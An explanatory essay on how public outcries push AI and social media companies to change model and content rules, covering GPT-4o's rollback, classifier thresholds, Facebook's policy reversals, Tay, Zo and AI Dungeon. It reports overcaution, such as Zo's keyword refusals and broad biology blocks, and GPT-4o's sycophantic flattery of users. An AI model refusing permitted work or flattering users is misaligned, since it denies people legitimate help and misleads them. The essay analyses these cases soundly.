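# How public controversies change the behavior rules of AI models

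## How AI companies set and change the behavior of a model

An AI company decides which requests its models answer, which they refuse, and how they respond in each case. The rules for this, whether written down or learned in training, are the model's behavior policy. Companies constantly revise these policies for ordinary commercial and technical reasons. Occasionally they revise one within hours or days because something a model did, or let people do, caused a public outcry.

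Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an AI feature, faced public objections and withdrew it within four days in July 2026. On July 7 it added an image generator called Muse Image to its chatbot, with a feature that let people generate images using public Instagram accounts. The feature was on by default. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to turn it off, and on July 9 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). The talent agency CAA also objected (Lindsay, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*, 2026). On July 10 Meta withdrew the feature and conceded that it had "missed the mark".

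Meta could act that fast because people objected to a separate feature that could be switched off. Most model behavior can't be switched off this way because it comes from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT, its chatbot. OpenAI starts from a base model and trains it on example answers written by people or by other models. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them with "reward signals" for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The company also adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, and safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag requests or outputs the company wants blocked or rerouted.

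A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter around it. Users often cannot tell which, though auditors have begun to measure how many refusals come from each. The difference matters to the company because the model and the filter are changed with different tools, which work at very different speeds.

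### The tools, from fastest to slowest

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, plus any time it spends on testing. In April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. Willison (2025), a software developer, posted a comparison of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

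Companies write prompts in ordinary language, so they can use them to target almost any behavior, but the side effects are hard to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a line to the prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests. On one of them the line lowered two models' scores by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days after shipping it. A prompt edit also doesn't change the trained model, so the underlying tendency remains.

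Switching a feature off is about as quick, once someone has decided to do it. It completely stops the behavior, but everyone who used the feature harmlessly loses it too. A milder option is to cap how long a conversation may run, or how many requests a person may make in a day, on the theory that problems appear in long or heavy use. These caps are server settings that the company can change within hours, but they apply regardless of content, so a long conversation about tax returns ends at the same point as one that has gone wrong. Companies can also change settings by mistake. When OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time in January 2026, it accidentally lowered a second setting and restored it only on February 4, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

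A rollback replaces a model version with an earlier one. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on the Monday after its prompt edit, and this took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Rollbacks are attractive because the company already knows how the earlier version behaves. But a rollback removes the whole update along with any improvements, and the GPT-4o update had also included work on memory and fresher data. A rollback also cannot fix a fault that the earlier version shares.

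Changing a safety classifier takes days to weeks, in the middle of the range, depending on how the company built it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the traditional method. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier is trained to reproduce those labels without being given the policy itself. If the policy changes, the company has to retrain the classifier. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in about two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

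OpenAI uses a classifier that is faster to update because it reads the written policy each time it judges a piece of content, so staff can change the rule by editing the text. In some launches, this sort of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the policy-reading model. Either kind of classifier can limit a change to one subject without altering how the model handles others. The company can further soften the effect with a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, although Anthropic blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract a model's reasoning.

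Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples and rewards, takes weeks to months. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Each candidate had to pass automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small group of users. Fine-tuning is the only tool so far that changes what the model is inclined to do. It can teach a model to answer one version of a question and decline another, which is impossible with a switch or cap. But what a model learns in one setting can also affect its behavior in others.

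In the best-documented case of this, OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who selected it, and the reward signal for that personality happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, which came out with the same habit, so the company added an instruction against it to the prompt of its coding tool. This stopgap came about five months after the first investigation, even though the habit harmed nobody and nobody at the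 company wanted to keep it.

The slowest way to change a model's behavior is to rewrite the model specification, the published document in which a company says how it wants its models to behave. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to its Model Spec, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the document usually describes behavior intended for zero to three months ahead, and that training may lag behind it. A change to the specification has no effect on a running model until someone trains or instructs the model to match. The model can also change before the specification does. OpenAI updated a model to respond better to people in distress on October 3, 2025, and extended the specification's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania on October 27. The specification gives outsiders a public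 standard for telling a malfunction from a policy.

### False positives and false negatives

People ask every day how many paracetamol tablets an adult can safely take in 24 hours. Nearly all of them have a headache or a fever, but a very few are thinking about an overdose and may type exactly the same words. If a classifier flags the request from someone with a headache, that is a false positive, a harmless request treated as harmful. If it passes the request from someone planning an overdose, that is a false negative.

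When very few of the people asking a question are at risk, a classifier can mostly flag people who aren't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people ask and 10 of them are at risk. A classifier that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag about 209 people, 200 of whom asked because they had a headache. Then the person it missed ends up in the news, and the company makes the classifier stricter. It now catches all 10 but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, which is 999 people. If the system turns those 999 people away, these are over-refusals, because the company's own rules allow the question.

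Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the company needs a classifier that is better at telling the cases apart, or a model that can give the dose and mention the danger in the same answer. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its "safety margin". For Fable 5 it made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch, and almost all biology questions fell within it, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 the company retrained the biology classifier, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks (rerouted requests) in its own tests. Anthropic gave no figure for dangerous requests, saying only that the new classifier still generally catches them.

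### Why the blunt tool comes first

The simplest reason to roll back an update is that the company does not yet know what went wrong. The morning after OpenAI's first fix to GPT-4o, an employee blamed the system prompt in a post that Willison quoted. Within the week, OpenAI pointed instead to training, particularly a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A targeted fix made that first morning would have addressed the wrong cause. A rollback removes the problem whatever its cause, as long as the update introduced it.

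Precise rules also require expert advice and training data that take time to collect. Anthropic spent several weeks redrawing its biology boundary, which meant rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company, producing new training data and retraining. It had knowingly started with a very broad block because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. OpenAI likewise often launches with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns the risks in use. Both companies judge that missing one request in a dangerous field could do far more harm than a large number of pointless refusals, which is hard to dispute for biological weapons. The harms are much closer in size when a chatbot jokes or discusses politics. Starting with strict rules is harder to defend on safety grounds in those areas, and probably has more to do with the fact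 that a single bad answer attracts more press coverage than thousands of needless refusals.

### The feedback loop

A model gives somebody a bad result (the incident), and other people hear about it. When the attention reaches the company that makes the model, the company decides whether to act and with which tool. If it makes a change, the next user encounters the new behavior and may complain about it.

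*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's general description of such loops. In her description, each level of a system sends control actions down and receives feedback from below, and accidents happen when safety limits are absent or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or delayed. AI companies have had all three kinds of feedback failure. OpenAI was missing feedback on sycophancy because it had no pre-launch test for it, and the feedback it did have was wrong because users in its small trial liked the flattering model. Anthropic's feedback was delayed. The company began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints, and fixed the last of three separate faults on April 20.

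How a company responds to feedback about a model depends heavily on who gives it. Users provide most of it, through ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but it is noisy. Journalists pick out single cases and make them widely known. Researchers and developers can often show the company problems it can reproduce. They also have complaints of their own, and in June 2026 they objected to hidden limits that Anthropic had placed on Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported the company's apology, its decision to make the limits visible, and a warning that users might see more false positives for a while. Advertisers can spend their money elsewhere. Politicians can threaten legislation or act as customers. For example, a Trump administration policy of July 2025 holds that federal agencies should contract only for models that are "truth-seeking" and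 "ideologically neutral" (Dai et al.). Courts can order a change or make the old behavior expensive. These groups want different things, so a change that satisfies one may lead another to complain.

Corrections converge when successive changes on one question get smaller and the company does not reverse them. They oscillate when the changes alternate in direction without getting smaller. A correction overshoots when it goes past the intended point and causes the opposite complaint. A company splits its users when it sets different rules for different groups, such as minors, adults or verified professionals.

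A single overshoot is weak evidence that a rule will keep swinging, because a smaller correction back toward the middle may end the swings. The size of the swings and the delay between them matter more, and with numbers for both, the feedback loop can be simulated. Companies can avoid arguing over where to draw a single line by setting different rules for different groups of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, explains that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." OpenAI has since written separate principles for users under 18, and its *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two tiers of access for approved security defenders. Anthropic runs a verification program for life scientists. Each scheme requires the company to find out who is asking, and someone who lies about it gets the wrong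 rules.

### Changes with other causes

Companies also use the same tools when there has been no public controversy. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and on the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, which meant that Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic was following a legal order, which it could not wait out like a controversy, though to users the suspension looked the same as a company withdrawing a product after a public outcry.

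A company's own monitoring can also lead it to change a model. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. A lawsuit works more slowly, but it keeps pressure on the company until the case ends, even if people stop posting about it.

The causes of a change often overlap. OpenAI was watching both internal signals and user feedback on the weekend it abandoned the GPT-4o update, and nobody outside the company can say how much each influenced the decision. A company statement that names the reason, as Meta's did when it cited feedback, is about the strongest evidence available, but a company may prefer to attribute a change to its users rather than to legal advice. Timing on its own is weak evidence. In early September 2025, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-5 begin refusing material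 on medication abortion, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion drugs. OpenAI had announced no change, and the researchers treat the coincidence as something to investigate further.

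## Social media rules under public pressure, 2005 to 2025

Social media companies have been changing their rules under public pressure for much longer than AI companies have. Researchers have therefore had time to describe how social media companies tend to respond and to test whether bad press is associated with new rules. Several of the rule changes are also old enough for us to see whether they lasted.

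### Shocks and exceptions

In *Public Platforms* (2016), media scholars Ananny and Gillespie described a cycle that starts with a "public shock", an incident that draws widely visible criticism, calls into question the basic way a platform works, and pushes its owners to behave differently. If critics press hard enough, the company may make an exception to its usual practice in particular circumstances.

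The main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway tunnels, demand for cars jumped, and Uber's pricing algorithm raised fares, reportedly more than doubling them in many cases. Riders accused the company of price gouging. Uber first defended the fares as a way to bring out more drivers, then dropped the increase on November 1 and promised drivers twice their normal fee. That offer ended a day later and reportedly cost $100,000. In July 2014 Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap fares in emergencies, and it applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in a shop in Sydney, and the algorithm raised fares for people leaving the area to as much as four times the usual rate. Uber removed the increase, offered refunds and later apologized.

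Ananny and Gillespie argue that exceptions like these leave the underlying system unchanged. An outcry usually concerns one incident at one company, and it fades once the company responds or the press moves on. The company largely sets the terms of the exception and can quietly undo it later. An exception can strengthen the ordinary rule, because people who argue about whether Uber should cap its fares in a hurricane have already accepted that it may raise them on a busy Friday night. Somebody also has to decide when the exception applies. When a blizzard threatened New York soon after the 2014 agreement, Uber said it would apply the cap only if New York declared a state of emergency.

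Ananny and Gillespie describe one case in detail and mention others briefly, so they show how the cycle can work but not how often it does. They also doubt that platforms have a stable normal state. In their view, large platforms constantly adjust to a "low hum of outrage" from users, and a shock is only a complaint the company failed to foresee. If that is right, a list of famous reversals will miss most of the changes companies make under pressure.

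### Bad press and new rules

In 2024, seven researchers, most of them at the University of Zurich, published a more systematic test of whether negative news coverage of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube made each company more likely to change its rules. They searched 26 American and British news outlets from 2005 to the start of 2021 and found 19,560 articles that named a platform in the headline and treated it as a company making decisions, rather than as the place where something happened. They also searched an archive of the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines (for YouTube, only the first two) and found 252 substantial changes since 2007, with 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

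To judge the tone of the articles, the team used a classifier that other researchers had trained on news about American politics. They trained it further on 1,035 sentences from their own collection, which three of them had labeled by hand. It then classified 80% of cases correctly. It did less well on negative articles, with an F1 score of 0.72 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged articles that really are negative with the share of negative articles that the classifier finds. The classifier marked about a third of the articles as negative. Most of those were about Facebook, and there were noticeably more of them after 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' personal data.

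The team then used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimated the hazard of a rule change, which is how likely a change is at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Because companies change their rules repeatedly, the team chose a version for recurrent events, which restarts the clock after each change. They also restarted the count of negative articles, on the theory that a rule change releases built-up pressure. They lagged the coverage by a week to give companies time to respond, and adjusted for the total amount of coverage, coverage that was not negative, coverage of regulation, and recent rule changes at competitors.

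The data supported the main hypothesis, that negative coverage goes together with rule changes. Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6% higher hazard of a rule change. This effect compounds, so ten more units would correspond to a hazard about 79% higher. The association was strongest in the first three months after a company's previous rule change and lasted until about week 32. After that, the estimate turned negative and was less certain.

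The team also expected the effect to depend on a company's profits, but they found no significant difference by quarterly net income, which doesn't rule one out. Finally, they expected criticism of a company's policies and strategic decisions to matter more than other criticism. Each unit of such criticism was associated with a 5% higher hazard of a rule change, which was not significantly different from the effect of negative coverage in general. By this measure, companies were about as likely to change their rules when criticized for a data leak as when criticized for the rules themselves.

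The researchers write that negative coverage "predicts" changes to the rules. In statistics, this means that knowing the coverage helps someone better guess whether a change will follow, not that the coverage caused the change. For example, a new privacy law could lead journalists to criticize a platform and the platform's lawyers to rewrite its privacy policy, even if nobody at the company read the articles.

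The team tried to rule out some such explanations. If companies were simply reacting to the same dramatic events, they would tend to change their rules together and when overall coverage was high. But a company's hazard of changing its rules was 32% lower when a competitor had recently changed its own, and slightly lower when total coverage was high. The team also checked whether rule changes led to more negative coverage over the next one to four weeks, but found no significant effect. The classifier's mistakes are probably not a serious problem either, since random errors are more likely to hide a real association than to create a false one. Still, the researchers acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish cause, and that their results may not hold outside the English-language press.

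A bigger limitation for the question of whether corrections settle is that the study counted rule changes without looking at what they did. If a company tightened a rule in March and loosened it in August, that would count as two changes.

Decode Democracy, a campaign against online political deception run by the American nonprofit MapLight, found many more changes in a much shorter period. Its *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counts at least 321 policy changes at nine platforms in the 18 months from August 2019 to January 2021. Facebook alone made 110 of them, nearly as many as the Zurich team found there in 14 years. But the Zurich team compared versions of formal documents, while Decode Democracy collected announcements from press releases and news reports, and included prominent cases where a platform enforced an existing rule. Platforms can evidently change what they do much more often than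 they change their terms of service.

Decode Democracy claims that this activity did little to reduce disinformation, because the platforms acted late and kept a business model that rewards polarizing posts. It gives persuasive examples of platforms acting late. Facebook announced its ban on false claims about covid vaccines on December 3, 2020, less than two weeks before the first Americans were vaccinated. But the group didn't measure what the changes achieved, and it concedes that their impact is "difficult to quantify". It was also campaigning for a bill in Congress at the time, so it had a reason to conclude that voluntary changes don't work. Some changes undid earlier ones. In August 2020, for instance, Facebook repealed its March ban on ads for hand sanitizer, disinfecting wipes and covid testing kits.

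### A photograph, an ad ban and a looser rulebook

In August 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian author's post that contained Nick Ut's 1972 photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted the photo in protest, and Facebook deleted her post too (Fortune, 2016). The Local's *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* (2016) reported Facebook's explanation that it would normally presume an image of a naked child to break its rules, and that some countries might treat it as child pornography. Facebook gave in and restored the photo on September 9, the same day Solberg posted it (DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016) carried the company's statement).

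In October, Facebook executives Kaplan and Osofsky (2016) announced in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* that the company would begin allowing more newsworthy items "even if they might otherwise violate our standards." In *Our approach to newsworthy content*, Meta later attributed the exception to the global criticism over the photo.

The exception has lasted, but Meta rarely uses it. Meta recorded 68 newsworthiness allowances in the year to June 2022, then 69, 32 and 44 in the next three years. A few of these cover a phrase or something similarly broad, so they affect more posts than the count suggests, but the number is still small for services with billions of users. This fits Ananny and Gillespie's argument fairly well, since Facebook kept its general rule against nudity and added exceptions to it. By 2018 it had written some of them into its public standards,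 including one for nudity in protests (WHYY's *Facebook updates community standards, expands appeals process*).

It also looks like convergence, because a large reversal led to smaller refinements and the photo is still up. But the exception created a new dispute about politicians, whose posts could benefit from it. In June 2021, Facebook changed how it applied the exception to politicians. Webb (2021), writing for the campaign group Media Matters, dismissed the change as minor because the company still would not fact-check politicians' posts. Politicians received 13 of the 68 allowances in the year to June 2022 and 20 of the 44 in the year to June 2025.

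In October 2019, Twitter announced a ban on political advertising, days after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended running politicians' ads without fact-checking them. Facebook changed course a year later, announcing on October 7, 2020, that it would stop all political, electoral and social issue ads in the United States once the polls closed on November 3 (Rosen, *Preparing for Election Day*, 2020). It told advertisers to expect the halt to last about a week (Axios, *Facebook says it will block political ads after polls close*, 2020).

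Facebook's ban on political ads lasted four months. On November 11, 2020, Facebook extended it by about a month (Bolden, 2020). On December 16 it made an exception for ads aimed at voters in Georgia, which was holding runoff elections for two Senate seats on January 5. Decode Democracy noted that by the time of the exception, the voter registration deadline had passed and early voting had begun. Facebook ended the exception on January 6, the day Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol (Bloomberg News, *Facebook to lift political advertising ban starting March 4*, 2021). It lifted the whole ban on March 4, 2021. Over the same months, Google lifted its own ban, reinstated it and lifted it again.

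The halt cost Facebook little. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) estimated that political ads brought in less than 5% of its revenue. Others were affected more. Facebook's systems could not tell election ads from ads about social issues, so the ban covered both. Campaign officials complained, and some advertisers moved their money to smart TVs and other outlets that disclose less about who is paying, according to Axios' *Facebook to lift political ad ban imposed after November election* (2021). Ads may also have been the wrong thing to restrict. BBC's *Facebook to halt political ads after US election* (2020) pointed out that ordinary posts spread much more widely than ads and were potentially more dangerous, but Facebook could not turn off posts. In the end, it returned to its original policy and promised a review.

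Meta's loosening of its rules in January 2025 was broader than either of these. On January 7 the company cut back fact-checking and eased its limits on what people could say about contentious topics such as immigration and gender identity (BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*). The hate speech changes applied worldwide at once, while other major changes applied only in the United States at first. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas. That figure is the campaign group's reading of what the new policies permitted, not a measurement of what Meta later did. Meta also began to rank political posts more like other posts, after several years of testing other approaches (Meta's *Our approach to political content*).

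No single incident explains this change. Meta presented it as a way to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and could point to years of complaints about wrongful removals. The change also came less than two weeks before Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended in 2021, began his second term as president. Meta's stated reasons and the change of president may each be part of the explanation. The change reversed part of a long tightening that had itself followed public pressure, so it is closer to oscillation than the photograph case is.

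### The Oversight Board

Facebook announced in 2018 that it would create an outside body, the Oversight Board, to review its decisions about content. It was facing complaints that it removed too little and too much. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how the company had failed to deal with hate speech during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, while users elsewhere saw it take down legitimate political speech and art. A board that decided hard cases on published principles could, in theory, keep the rules from changing with each week's news. The company used it this way in January 2021, when it suspended Trump's account indefinitely and left the final decision to the Board. Decode Democracy called that dodging responsibility, but a company under that much pressure arguably should want an outside ruling.

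Meta funds the Oversight Board and has committed to follow its rulings on individual pieces of content. Meta can ignore the Board's recommendations about the rules themselves, as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* explains. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and puts 74% of them in a favorable category. That category includes recommendations Meta has carried out, those in progress, and those Meta describes as work it already does, so the share that changed anything must be lower.

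Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that, after guidance from the Board, the company improved the notices it sends when it removes content that a government has reported as breaking local law. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The Board has had much less influence over when and how far Meta changes its rules. It had no way to stop the January 2025 overhaul. In April, the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that the Board was becoming more permissive toward harmful speech. If so, the Board was moving in the same direction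 as the company whose rules it was supposed to keep steady, though a handful of decisions is weak evidence of such a shift.

Meta's looser rules didn't end wrongful removals either. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for removing the Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement and for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for reelection. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Board answered that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the Instagram error and that expert reviewers should have handled Lula's case. It also repeated its request, made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta publish data on how well its election measures work.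 Meta still publishes counts of things like removed accounts, which measure the volume of its enforcement but not its accuracy.

### From posts to models

AI companies respond to public pressure in much the same way, with feature pauses and rollbacks. Like those measures, the ad halt stopped a lot of harmless activity. It also suggests some caution about temporary measures, since a company can announce a one-week pause without knowing what would allow it to end.

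The main difference is that a platform judges other people's posts, while an AI company changes what its own product produces. Facebook could restore one photograph without changing its nudity rule or affecting anyone else's posts. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, there is usually no post to remove or restore, so to prevent the next one the company has to change the system itself, which normally affects everyone who uses that version. Meta's few dozen newsworthiness allowances a year, each reviewed by people, have no close equivalent in a system that answers millions of new questions a day. An AI company that wants an exception has to describe it in general terms and hope the model applies it in the right cases.

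The difference has exceptions. When Meta changes how it ranks political posts, it changes what many people see at once, and none of them can point to a deleted post. AI companies can also limit some changes to certain groups of users.

Platforms and AI companies also differ in how easily they can blame users. A platform can point out that somebody else wrote the offending post, and Ananny and Gillespie note that American law has long protected platforms from liability for what their users do. An AI company can blame a user for asking, but it cannot so easily blame the user for words its own model wrote. This probably makes AI companies quicker to act, and it gives them more reason to refuse a borderline request than a platform has to delete a borderline post.

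Outsiders also have less to study with AI models than with social media. Users often know when a platform removes their post and can appeal, and researchers can compare old and new versions of the platform's terms of service. An AI company can retrain a model without changing its published rules, so research on how AI companies respond to public pressure depends more on incident records and repeated tests of the models.

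An outside board for AI would need to do a different job from Meta's Oversight Board, because a ruling on one conversation would settle very little. It would have to review system prompts, classifier thresholds and test results, preferably before a change reaches users. The Oversight Board has sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved that process forward, according to Quartz (2026). Meta has committed to fund the Board through 2028, and the two are still discussing whether it should work for other companies.

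## Withdrawn chatbots and early filters, 2016 to 2022

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, a company whose chatbot caused a scandal usually took it offline. Companies that kept a chatbot running relied on crude filters, which blocked many harmless conversations and still missed some harmful ones.

### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it, as Fortune (2016) reported. Tay learned immediately from what users wrote, and its "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a tweet. Trolls organized to feed it racist slogans, and it soon posted tweets that called for a race war and blamed Jews for the September 11 attacks. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* reports that Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. By then it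 had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019).

Microsoft apologized on March 25 and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate "malicious intent". Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, then shut it down again after it tweeted about drugs. Tay became the usual comparison for chatbots that produce racist output, including xAI's Grok in 2025.

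Rolling Tay back to an earlier copy would not have fixed it, because the fault was in how the bot learned, and users could have taught that copy the same slogans. Another chatbot company, Pandorabots, required a human supervisor to approve anything a bot learned from one user before the bot could use it with others. Its chief executive told Quartz that trolls had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots the way users had corrupted Tay, and had failed.

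Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided whole subjects. When it appeared in December 2016, it would not discuss Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported. A Quartz writer who chatted with Zo for over a year found that certain words triggered a refusal regardless of context. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted about going to church on Sunday. If a user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation.

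Zo could refuse to comfort someone bullied for being Muslim, yet these restrictions didn't reliably prevent offensive answers. In 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion.

The change from Tay to Zo is the first documented overshoot involving chatbots. Microsoft replaced a bot that would repeat anything with one that would not discuss a bar mitzvah, and was then criticized for making the bot too restrictive. This criticism was much less widespread than the criticism of Tay and came mostly from journalists. After Quartz asked about the refusals in 2018, Microsoft loosened a few of them slightly. Zo began trying to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, but it still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft discontinued Zo in stages in 2019, so it is unknown whether further corrections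 would have led to a sensible rule.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a Utah startup, launched it in December 2019 and moved it to OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3 model in July 2020. Many players used it to write erotica. OpenAI required most customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

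OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed players prompting Latitude's game AI Dungeon to write sexual stories involving children, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's own account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says instead that Latitude learned of such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. In either version, the pressure came from a supplier that could shut the game down, before there was any public outcry. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence, or quickly build its own. It built a filter and began testing it on April 26 without telling players.

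Players found almost immediately that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player described a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples of material the filter should have caught but didn't. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, which would explain both kinds of error, since a list of words can't distinguish a child's age from a laptop's.

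Players were at least as angry about their privacy. Latitude's staff read flagged stories to check the filter, and if a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other private stories too. Some players had used the game to work through painful experiences, including childhood sexual abuse. At about the same time, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had exposed everyone's stories, and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. In May, someone posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. According to a later notice from AI Dungeon, the leak came from a contractor labeling data for OpenAI, which had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

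Latitude's software also banned some players automatically, and some of those bans were mistakes. Some players lost their accounts because of text the model had written. The model sometimes produced forbidden material by itself because both the data Latitude had used to fine-tune it and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe text.

The backlash hurt the company, which had about 20 employees. The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within about three weeks, according to Utah Business. A new competitor called NovelAI, which used a model outside OpenAI's control, attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server in a few days.

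In August 2021 Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that when a request set off OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. This was an early example of a fallback, and it slowed responses for players. Under Latitude's later policy, described in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, nobody reviews unpublished single-player stories or penalizes players for them. The game generates several possible replies and shows one that passes its filter, so players rarely see an error.

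Latitude never lifted the ban on sexual content involving children. It relaxed its enforcement methods and has not gone back to the old ones, so the case looks more like convergence than Zo's does. Latitude says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters, though that may be partly because the angriest players left.

### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta handled two scandals in opposite ways within about three months. On August 5, 2022, it released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States. Users had to acknowledge that it might make offensive statements and agree not to provoke them. The chatbot still made racist comments, which drew bad press over the weekend. On Monday, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive responses "painful" but defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots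 (Fortune, 2022). Meta left BlenderBot 3 online.

Pineau's statement in Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) defended the bot by reporting that a quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of its messages and had flagged 0.11% of them, or about 290, as inappropriate. The true rate was probably higher. When Meta's researchers later paid people to review conversations that users had agreed to share, the reviewers judged 0.6% of the bot's responses inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in hostile ones.

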